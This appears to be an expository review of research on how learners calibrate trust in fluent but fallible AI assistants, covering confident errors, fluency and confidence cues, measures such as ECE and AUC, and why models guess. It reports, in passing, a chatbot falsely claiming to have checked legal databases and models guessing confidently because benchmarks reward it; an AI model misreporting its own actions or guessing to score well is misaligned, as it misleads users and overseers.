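# Calibrating trust in fluent but fallible AI assistants, and why learners miss confident errors

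## What it means for trust to match reliability

AI assistants are conversational programs built on large language models, and students now use them as tutors, homework helpers and reference books. The assistants are often right, but when they are wrong, the wording usually gives no sign of it. Learners therefore have to decide how much to rely on answers without being able to see how good they are. Researchers use the term *trust calibration* for how closely a person's estimate of an assistant's reliability matches its actual reliability.

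Suppose a student revising for a statistics exam asks an assistant what a p-value of 0.03 means. The assistant replies fluently that there is a 3% probability that the null hypothesis (the assumption of no real effect) is true, so the student can be 97% confident that the treatment works. This answer uses the right vocabulary, but it is false. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed *if* the null hypothesis holds. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, the result doesn't measure how probable that hypothesis is. This is one of the American Statistical Association's six principles on p-values, which the Association for Psychological Science has reprinted. A student who has to ask what a p-value means probably doesn't know this principle, and so is unlikely to notice the error.

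A language model writes a reply one word or word fragment at a time, using statistical patterns in its training text to compute which is likely to come next. The same procedure produces true and false sentences, so both can have the same grammar, tone and layout. Search tools and filters remove some errors, as Shao (2025) points out in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, but others get through, and models often guess when they could admit ignorance.

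Right and wrong answers can resemble each other in content as well as tone. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 90 statistics exam questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6. On the 73 multiple-choice questions, the models scored between 55% and 78%. The researchers then used a topic model (a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together) to analyze the explanations, and found no evidence that right and wrong answers differed in the topics they covered. The test is coarse, since a topic model would miss a reversed inequality, and a few of the questions could not be answered without results from an earlier question. Still, a reader could not have told the right answers from the wrong ones by checking whether the explanation covered the right topics. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models taking a graduate economics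 exam got more than four in ten problems wrong, although most of their explanations were coherent.

*Hallucination* is the usual name for a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, would reserve the word for confident errors and treat a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the reader to consider. Shao counts hallucinations as misinformation in the broad sense of content that contradicts the best available evidence, but argues that they arise differently. People spread falsehoods because they are biased, mistaken or trying to deceive. A hallucination has no belief or aim behind it, and often no identifiable author. Many of the questions people ordinarily use to judge a claim, such as who is making it, what they stand to gain and whether they sound unsure, are therefore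 of little help.

The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, since Shao's own opening case is a Google search summary that repeated a human-written April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The distinction also affects how to interpret experiments. Many researchers use *planted errors*, mistakes they deliberately put into an assistant's answer to see whether people catch them. A planted error has an author and a purpose, so it is at best a stand-in for a hallucination.

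### Trust and reliance

In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* reviewed research on how people work with autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, and described two opposite failures, relying on automation too much and relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* depended on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

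Lee and See define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and they write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

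Trust is a learner's belief or attitude about how far an assistant can be depended on, and reliance is what the learner does, such as copying an answer without checking it. *Overreliance* is accepting wrong answers, and *underreliance* is rejecting right ones. Lee and See call these failures of behaviour misuse and disuse, and pair them with two failures of attitude, overtrust and distrust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust" to "distrust" because the harm is that the user misses out on help.

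Trust can be correct on average and still be of little use. Suppose an assistant gets 95% of definitions right and 65% of probability puzzles. If the two kinds of question are equally common, a student who estimates its reliability at 80% for both is correct on average, but underestimates it on definitions and overestimates it on puzzles. In Lee and See's terms, the student's trust has poor *resolution*, because large differences in the assistant's ability produce little or no difference in trust, and low *specificity*, because it applies to the system as a whole and not to its separate functions.

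Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales because it is an attitude, but they have to observe reliance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show why trust ratings can't substitute for observing reliance. In their first experiment, undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. These students later rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in a group whose assistant had been right all four times. Even so, 61% of the students in the group given wrong answers adopted the model's answer on the fifth question.

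Some of that 61% can be explained without misplaced trust. Each student had felt very unsure about the fifth question, the assistant was by then arguing for the right answer about half the time, and the researchers estimated that around 40% would have switched by chance. Ratings and behaviour also moved in the same direction, since 95% of the other group adopted the assistant's answer. But anyone who saw only the rating of 2.5 would have expected these students to take the advice much less often than they did.

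Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found a similar split between trust and use when they interviewed eight graduate students. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the accuracy of AI but used it heavily because it was available at any hour and nobody was judging them. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the students' reliance was self-reported. The interviews do suggest that convenience and embarrassment affect what people do without changing what they believe about accuracy. Task difficulty may have a similar effect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, cites experiments in which task complexity changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much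 they trusted it.

### A hundred answers, three learners

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Learner A accepts everything. Learner B has heard that assistants make things up but cannot tell where, so B rejects 20 answers at random, on average 18 right and 2 wrong. Learner C knows a little of the subject and rejects 8 answers, 2 right and 6 wrong.

| | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted (overreliance) | Right, rejected (underreliance) | Wrong, rejected |
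|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner B | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Learner C | 88 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Learner A may have perfectly calibrated trust. Asked how often the assistant is right, A might well say "nine times in ten", yet A would still accept all ten errors, because knowing the overall rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. That takes *discrimination*, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones case by case, and only C has any.

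Learner B's suspicion removes two errors but also 18 right answers. Of the 80 answers B keeps, 8 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10%. Of the 92 that C keeps, 4 are wrong, a little over 4%. Matching the number of rejections to the true error rate would not help B either, because rejecting ten answers at random catches one error on average and loses nine right answers.

Believing something false is often worse than missing something true, but B's trade is worthwhile only if an accepted error does more than nine times the harm of a lost right answer. If errors are that harmful, B would do better to stop using the assistant altogether. If "rejecting" means looking the answer up, B spends time on 20 checks to find two errors, while C makes eight checks to find six. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* raises the related worry that lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system entirely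 without improving their judgement.

The evidence is mixed on whether wary people catch more errors. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which the participants who scored highest on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures, while the others detected 19%. But when Tiffany Li's team planted errors in a statistics tutor, the less trusting learners reported more of them, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025).

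The table also shows why measuring reliance takes two numbers. Learner C accepts 92 of 100 answers, and so does someone who rejects eight right answers and accepts every error. Because a single acceptance rate cannot distinguish them, researchers often measure reliance on good and bad output separately, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. Not all studies do this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found that only 22 papers from 729 search results on people making decisions with AI met their criteria, mainly that a study objectively measure whether reliance was appropriate.

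*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance more narrowly: a person starts with the right decision, receives wrong advice and switches. This definition isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires the person to commit to an answer first. A learner new to a topic often has no initial answer, so the broader definition, accepting a wrong answer, suits learners better.

The 90/10 split is invented, but some real systems come close to it. For *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave on a mock statistics exam in January 2024. They counted anything that might confuse a first-term student as an error and found errors in about 7% of the feedback, even though the model had the instructors' correct answers to work from. Other systems make far fewer errors. *AI tutoring can safely and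 effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which supervising tutors found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages that the tutoring model LearnLM drafted, or about 0.1%.

These rates are not strictly comparable, because Herklotz and colleagues included feedback that was merely confusing, whereas the British tutors flagged only content that was harmful or factually wrong. Even so, the right level of trust depends on the model. Accepting everything is close to ideal at LearnLM's rate but a poor policy with a model that misses a third of its exam questions.

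### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Whether people accept or reject an answer shows their trust only coarsely, so many studies instead ask how sure they are that each answer is right. Two measures summarise these ratings.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, write it as

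$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where *N* is the number of answers, *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in band *m*, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in that band. Say a learner rates 50 answers at 96% and 46 of them are right (92%), then rates another 50 at 70% and 44 of them are right (88%). The gaps are 4 and 18 points, and the ECE is 11 points. Zero would be perfect. The learner was slightly overconfident in the first band and badly underconfident in the second, and the ECE does not show this, because it ignores the direction of each gap.

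The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If three right answers are rated 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones are rated 85 and 50, there are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If "accept" counts as a high rating and "reject" as a low one, learners A and B both score 0.5 and learner C scores 0.79.

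A good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The same is true of Learner A, who says "90%" a hundred times.

Steyvers and colleagues used both measures on people without specialist knowledge, who read a model's explanation and judged how likely its answer was to be right. The errors occurred naturally in answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. The readers' AUC was about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw, gave an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78.

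Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and asked how many right answers it would have to withhold, along with wrong ones, to lower its error rate to 5%. With an AUC of 0.71, it would lose 52% of its right answers, and with 0.85, about 28%. The loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. A learner who filters answers by how right they sound faces the same kind of trade-off, and the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments would face it with an AUC of 0.6.

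## Theories of why confident errors are believed

The readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Four explanations come from research on judgement, testimony and monitoring: fluent prose feels true, an assured tone sounds like knowledge, beginners have nothing to check an answer against, and people overlook rare errors. A rival view is that most of this needs no special explanation, because anyone who follows a usually reliable adviser will accept some wrong answers. Much of the evidence is older than language models, so applying it to assistants involves some guesswork.

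### Processing fluency

*Processing fluency* is how easy a message feels to take in. The theory is that people notice this ease, can't tell where it comes from, and take it as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, asked 229 undergraduates to judge 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". The students judged a statement true more often when it appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, than in green, yellow or light blue. The colour of the text has no bearing on where a city is, so the statements probably seemed truer because they were easier to read.

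The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repetition, which also makes a statement easier to process, had an effect of about 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) reports that people were also more inclined to believe an aphorism when it rhymed ("Birds of a feather flock together") than when it didn't ("Birds of a feather flock conjointly").

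A polished delivery can also mislead students about how much they have learned. In 2013, Carpenter and colleagues filmed the same short lecture in two styles. In one, the speaker stood upright and talked smoothly, and in the other she slouched and read haltingly from notes. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more of it, but they did not. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later got the same result in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. If assistants have a similar effect, a student could believe a wrong explanation and also feel that they had understood the topic. But the lecture studies measured students' sense of their own learning, not their belief in a claim. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* also distinguishes a lecturer's clarity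 from legible type, and doubts that contrived laboratory effects of legibility do much harm to real studying.

Evidence conflicts on whether people think more critically when text is harder to read, as we would expect if ease of reading makes them less critical. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues found in 2007 that hard-to-read type made people reason more carefully. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled one of their experiments with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect on how many puzzles people solved. But Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, report four studies in which harder-to-read text made people less receptive to impressive-sounding nonsense.

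The theory is also difficult to apply to assistants because their prose is consistently smooth. Wänke and Hansen (2015) argue in *Relative Processing Fluency* that people respond mainly to changes in ease. In one of their experiments, high-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast differed from that of the statements just before. In another, repeated statements seemed truer when new ones were mixed in, but not when the whole list was familiar. An assistant's polish might therefore matter a great deal to a student who has just put down a difficult textbook, but very little by the twentieth message of a chat.

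Researchers could test the fluency theory by giving people polished and clumsy versions of the same answers, some mixed together and some in separate batches. If polish made no difference to belief even in the mixed set, the theory would be wrong about AI text. If polish made a difference only in the mixed set, the theory would explain less about long conversations than people usually assume.

Relying on fluency can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach use Bayes' theorem to show that fluency is a reliable cue to truth provided that most of the statements a person has met are true. For a single answer, the theorem can be written as

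$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{fluent})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{false})}$$

The last fraction measures how much a reader can learn from fluency about whether an answer is true. If an assistant's false answers are just as fluent as its true ones, the fraction is 1 and the reader learns nothing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people gave fluent hallucinations an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result fits the fluency theory and the other explanations equally well, since all of them predict that people will struggle to tell true text from false.

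### Confidence as a cue

Listeners can give some weight to a person's confident tone, partly because bluffing is risky and speakers therefore have a reason to avoid it. Tenney and colleagues showed this risk in 2007 with mock witnesses. People found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones, but a witness who had been confident about something that turned out to be false lost more credibility than one who had been unsure.

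A model's assured tone doesn't come with the same safeguard. A company may lose customers if its assistant errs too often, but nothing happens to the model when a student notices a single mistake, and usually the student doesn't notice. *Beyond "Made with AI"* makes a related economic argument about polish. Professional-sounding text used to take expertise or effort to write, so readers could infer something about the writer from it. Now it takes almost no expertise or effort, but readers still trust it as they did before.

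In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), the philosopher P.D. Magnus describes five ways people ordinarily decide whether to believe a source they don't know, and argues that all of them work less well on chatbots, to some degree. One is to judge the source's style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so the style is evidence of knowledge, but a language model learns to produce the style directly. Another is to judge whether the claim is plausible, which normally counts for more when a speaker is asserting something than when they are guessing. Magnus argues that chatbots don't distinguish between asserting and guessing, and that whether their phrasing is timid or confident doesn't depend on the claim.

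Magnus argues that authority fails too, because a chatbot has a model of how people talk but no independent model of the world. This is the most disputable step, and the examples date from 2023, when the usual version of ChatGPT couldn't look anything up. Assistants can now search databases and quote what they find. The point about style still holds, because it requires only that a model can write like an expert on subjects where it is unreliable. The warning about asking the same chatbot for a second opinion also holds. When a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, it replied that it had checked the legal databases, which it could not do.

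Other cues have the same weakness. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations strongly shaped how people evaluated model output, and could hide factual errors. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) examined what happens to hedges when AI systems pass a text along to one another, using one cautious and one assertive text about artificial sweeteners. Retelling made the cautious text more assertive. Readers found the retold versions of both texts more credible, by 0.64 and 0.90 points, and thought their level of confidence was more appropriate. Retelling had a weaker effect on what readers intended to do, so sounding authoritative may change opinions of a text more than decisions.

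Polish and assurance usually come together in an assistant's answers, which makes it difficult to say which of them persuades. A clean experiment would separate them, by pitting clumsy but certain answers against elegant but hesitant ones. If confidence is the cue, readers should prefer the clumsy answers, and if they consistently prefer the elegant ones, ease of reading matters more. Readers should also give less credit to certainty after seeing the assistant make confident mistakes, as they did with the witnesses. (Some people may trust a computer's answer whatever its tone, because they expect machines to be accurate, a belief known as the machine heuristic.)

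### The novice's checking problem

People tend to check an answer when it conflicts with something they know, because the conflict interrupts their reading. A beginner who knows nothing relevant notices no conflict, so they read on without checking.

Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. One reply named the thesis's proponents as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which anybody can see is wrong because two of the names don't match. Other replies named a James, a Rudner and a Douglas, and could sound plausible while still being wrong. Only someone familiar with the handful of papers on the subject would have noticed those errors.

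A beginner might reasonably test an assistant on topics they already know and, if it does well, trust it on the rest. This works with a human expert because the expert's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the student's does. It worked badly in Magnus's case. ChatGPT gave good answers about inductive risk, a widely discussed neighbouring topic, and then terrible ones about the thesis. Starting with the familiar topic even made the result worse, because when ChatGPT was asked about the thesis without that lead-in, it replied that it had no information.

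Beginners also get less help from fluency than experts do. Across five experiments with 712 participants, *Truth feels easy* found that people experienced true statements as easier to process than false ones when they knew which were true. One of the experiments also included statements whose truth people didn't know, and the difference disappeared for those statements. So ease may reflect knowledge in an expert, but a beginner can learn little from it. Yet people rely on ease most when they have little other knowledge to go on, as *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) notes. In *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, Mahmoud (2026) sees the same pattern among programming students, who can find fluent output most persuasive where they are least able to challenge it.

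Learning and checking also compete for attention. A student working through a proof has to remember new definitions, follow each step, and check whether each step is right. People under mental load judge a message more by how it feels and less by its content. Mahmoud cites a review of 64 studies by Adejumo and colleagues, which found that wrong or misleading output can add to a student's mental burden. When it does, the student has less attention left to catch the error.

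Knowledgeable people miss errors too, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain why people believe them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. People also don't always use what they know. Repeating the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean makes it more believable even to people who know that the Pacific is larger.

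*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI helpers, found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using the AI. Some strong teams rejected good advice, and some weak ones took bad advice. The teams were generally hard to mislead, giving up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time. But quiz players usually have their own answer before they hear the AI's, while beginners often don't. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time. Similarly, a student whose misconception matches the assistant's mistake sees no disagreement that would prompt a check.

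The theory would be weakened if relevant knowledge did not help learners catch errors. To test this, researchers could teach half of a class a fact that contradicts a planted error and the other half an unrelated fact, then give everyone the same answer to read. If the theory is right, the first half should catch the error more often.

### Rare errors

A student reading 20 messages a day would see a factual error roughly every five weeks at the error rate in LearnLM's British trial. People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the *prevalence effect*. Asking several people may not solve the problem, because *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026)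 points out that people who see the same low rate of targets can start making the same mistakes, which don't cancel out.

Related research concerns *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something over a long period. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises this research as showing that detection gets worse as signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. *Vigilance and Sustained Attention* describes an experiment in which an automated system failed once during a 30-minute session. In two of three groups, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is impossible for humans.

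*Vigilance impossible* observed airline pilots at work in the cockpit and found that their monitoring did not deteriorate over long periods. Pilots missed things when other tasks interrupted them or when their minds wandered, which happened often. Studying with an assistant is more like this than like staring at a radar screen, since the student is reading, typing and thinking about the subject. The prevalence effect therefore seems more relevant to students than the slow decline over a long watch, although the evidence for it comes mostly from searches for visible objects, and a false sentence looks no different from a true one.

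The rarity of errors can't explain why people accept them from an assistant that gets a third of its exam questions wrong. Rarity becomes a better explanation as assistants improve, but it also becomes harder to study, because the remaining errors may be subtler as well as rarer. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to plant identical errors among different numbers of right answers. If people catch the same share of errors when one answer in 100 is wrong as when one in five is, rarity is not why they miss them. An experiment that plants errors in a large fraction of the answers may overestimate how many errors people would catch in ordinary use.

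### The case for deferring

Learner B rejected answers at random and discarded far more right answers than wrong ones. Students who can't tell which answers are wrong therefore do best to accept them all, as long as the assistant is right more often than they would be alone. The less students trust their own answers, the more likely deferring is to look like the better choice.

Even a student with some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones should often defer to the assistant. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the odds that an answer is wrong are 1 to 19. Suppose an answer seems odd to the student, and wrong answers seem odd three times as often as right ones. The odds rise to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. The answer is still probably right, so a student who has to accept or reject it on the spot should accept it. If the student can look it up, and a check always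 reveals an error, then checking is worthwhile when an undetected error would be more than about seven times as bad as the effort of checking. Before the odd feeling is taken into account, the threshold is 20 times. Students who let most answers through may be weighing this roughly correctly, and what some researchers call "cognitive surrender" might in some cases be a sensible use of time.

In an earlier debate about autopilots, Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals. An operator who checks as often as the machine's record warrants will still miss some failures, so showing complacency requires comparing people with the best possible checking schedule. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made this comparison for a flight simulation. Applied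 to earlier data, its model showed that people working with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the optimum, so the comparison does not always rule out complacency.

Checking less can be rational even when it lowers accuracy. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who weighs the benefit of finding out more against the effort. Advice can make further investigation no longer worth the effort, and in some kinds of decision the person then chooses worse, on average, than they would have without advice. They are still better off overall because of the effort they save. This works well for somebody who only needs the answer, but it may be bad for a student, who often learns through that effort.

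The strongest evidence against a general bias towards deferring is that people often defer too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept the right answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. By these figures, people ended up right in about 52% of disagreements, but would have been right in about 62% if they had always followed the AI.

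Berger and colleagues distinguish between a general reluctance to take advice and a failure to tell good advice from bad, and conclude that people show both. Their data come from classification tasks, where people could form their own view, so a beginner asking for an explanation may not be as reluctant, but would probably still fail to tell good advice from bad.

People may rate wrong answers as plausible only because they rate every answer generously, so high ratings alone can't distinguish reasonable deference from the other explanations. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) suggests using 1 minus the AUC of people's plausibility ratings, which generosity alone doesn't affect. A value above 0.5 means that people tend to rate errors as more plausible than correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues' readers would score about 0.4, so the errors did not fool them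 in this stronger sense.

In a more direct test, researchers would tell people how often the assistant is right on each kind of question, then vary only the wording. Someone who defers for good reasons should ignore polish and tone that are unrelated to accuracy. They should also check more when errors become more harmful or checking becomes easier. If acceptance depends on the wording and hardly changes with the stakes, the rational account fails. The effect of rarity needs a separate test, because a reasonable person also becomes less suspicious when errors are rare. Researchers could pay people for each error they catch. Those who had decided that suspicion wasn't worthwhile should start catching more errors, while also raising more false alarms. Those whose attention had lapsed would improve less.

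Jones and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing whether people stop deferring to an assistant when they should. Most of the students whose assistant had been wrong every time still accepted its next answer. A good track record can't explain this, but chance and good arguments may explain some of it.

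## How well a model's confident wording tracks its accuracy

How sure an assistant sounds is a useful signal only if it sounds surer when it is right. Researchers can test this without human readers by asking a model questions with known answers and comparing the wording of its right and wrong replies. For several leading models of 2025, the wording of a reply to a plain question gave almost no clue to whether the reply was right.

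### Hedges and right answers

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected crowd workers' ratings of how confident 10,000 sentences sounded and trained a small program to predict such ratings. They then asked models short factual questions and used the program to score each reply, counting "I don't know" as zero.

On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers, the confidence of GPT-5's wording predicted whether it was correct no better than chance (AUC 0.50). Claude Sonnet 4 reached an AUC of 0.62 and GPT-5 mini 0.76, though GPT-5 mini's lead may come mostly from declining to answer. On the questions it did answer, the confidence of its wording differed from its accuracy by 48 points on average.

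Telling the models to hedge when unsure helped some of them a lot. Claude Sonnet 4's AUC rose to 0.82, but GPT-5's rose only to 0.53. GPT-5 did better when the researchers asked it for a numerical confidence score (0.72), whereas Claude Sonnet 4's scores were no better than chance (0.49). GPT-5 could therefore give some information about its own reliability, but its prose didn't convey it, and a student who asks an ordinary question sees only the prose. A 2024 study by Yona, Aharoni and Geva had found hedges unreliable whatever the prompt, but it compared them with the consistency of a model's answers rather than their accuracy.

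Training can make a model's hedges more informative without special instructions. Tao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each question ten times and trained it to hedge more when its answers varied more. Its AUC rose from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.73 on one set of questions, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

All these models are over a year old, and a one-line fact is very different from a page of explanation. Average ratings also hide disagreement between readers. Tao and colleagues point out that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence.

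A model's words of uncertainty may also correspond to different probabilities from the ones people attach to them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 phrases and prompted models to use such phrases in their answers. For each phrase, they then fitted the value that best predicted whether the answer was right. These are some of the values for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

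| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The model's more confident phrases weren't always better signs of a correct answer. "I think" was a slightly better sign than "almost certain" and a much better one than "very likely", so a reader couldn't correct for the model's wording by discounting every phrase by the same amount. The values are fitted weights, not the share of answers that were right, so the zero for "likely" doesn't mean that every such answer was wrong.

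When Duan and colleagues took the phrases at their ordinary human meaning, the phrases predicted accuracy better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUC was 0.41, meaning that answers that sounded surer were if anything more likely to be wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it chose its phrases from a list the researchers supplied, so its hedges in an ordinary chat might track its accuracy differently.

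One possible remedy is to rewrite the reply after the model has produced it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a method that first estimates how confident a reply sounds and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that match the corrected figure and has a language model work them into the text. This improved calibration by up to 58% on five open models. However, language models, not people, judged how confident the hedges sounded, so experiments with human readers are needed to find out whether people would interpret the hedges as intended.

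### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident errors to two stages of training. In the first, *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so it has little information about a person's birthday if the date appears in that text once or never.

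Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine showing the model a mixture of valid and false statements in equal numbers, and using the probabilities it assigns to sort them. Let err<sub>judge</sub> be the share it sorts wrongly, and err the share of its own output that is false. Then

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny, and pretraining tends to make δ small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will sort about half of them wrongly, so nearly all the birthdays it produces will be false. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get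 at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is true even if the training text contains no errors.

Hallucinations are not inevitable, though. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Pretraining doesn't lead to such a program because the program would be badly calibrated in the sense of δ. The second stage, *post-training*, turns the text imitator into an assistant and could in principle teach it to abstain, but often hasn't. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

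Kalai and colleagues blame confident errors on the way developers score models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Guessing gives a better average score however small *p* is, even for a birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give some, but might still score it below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

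Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *c* points. A guess earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses *c* points with probability 1 − *p*, so it beats "I don't know" when

$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. To set the threshold at *t*, the examiner deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. They propose stating the threshold in each question's instructions in the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence on what developers aim for.

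OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. The last two columns show their calculated scores per 100 questions under each scheme.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

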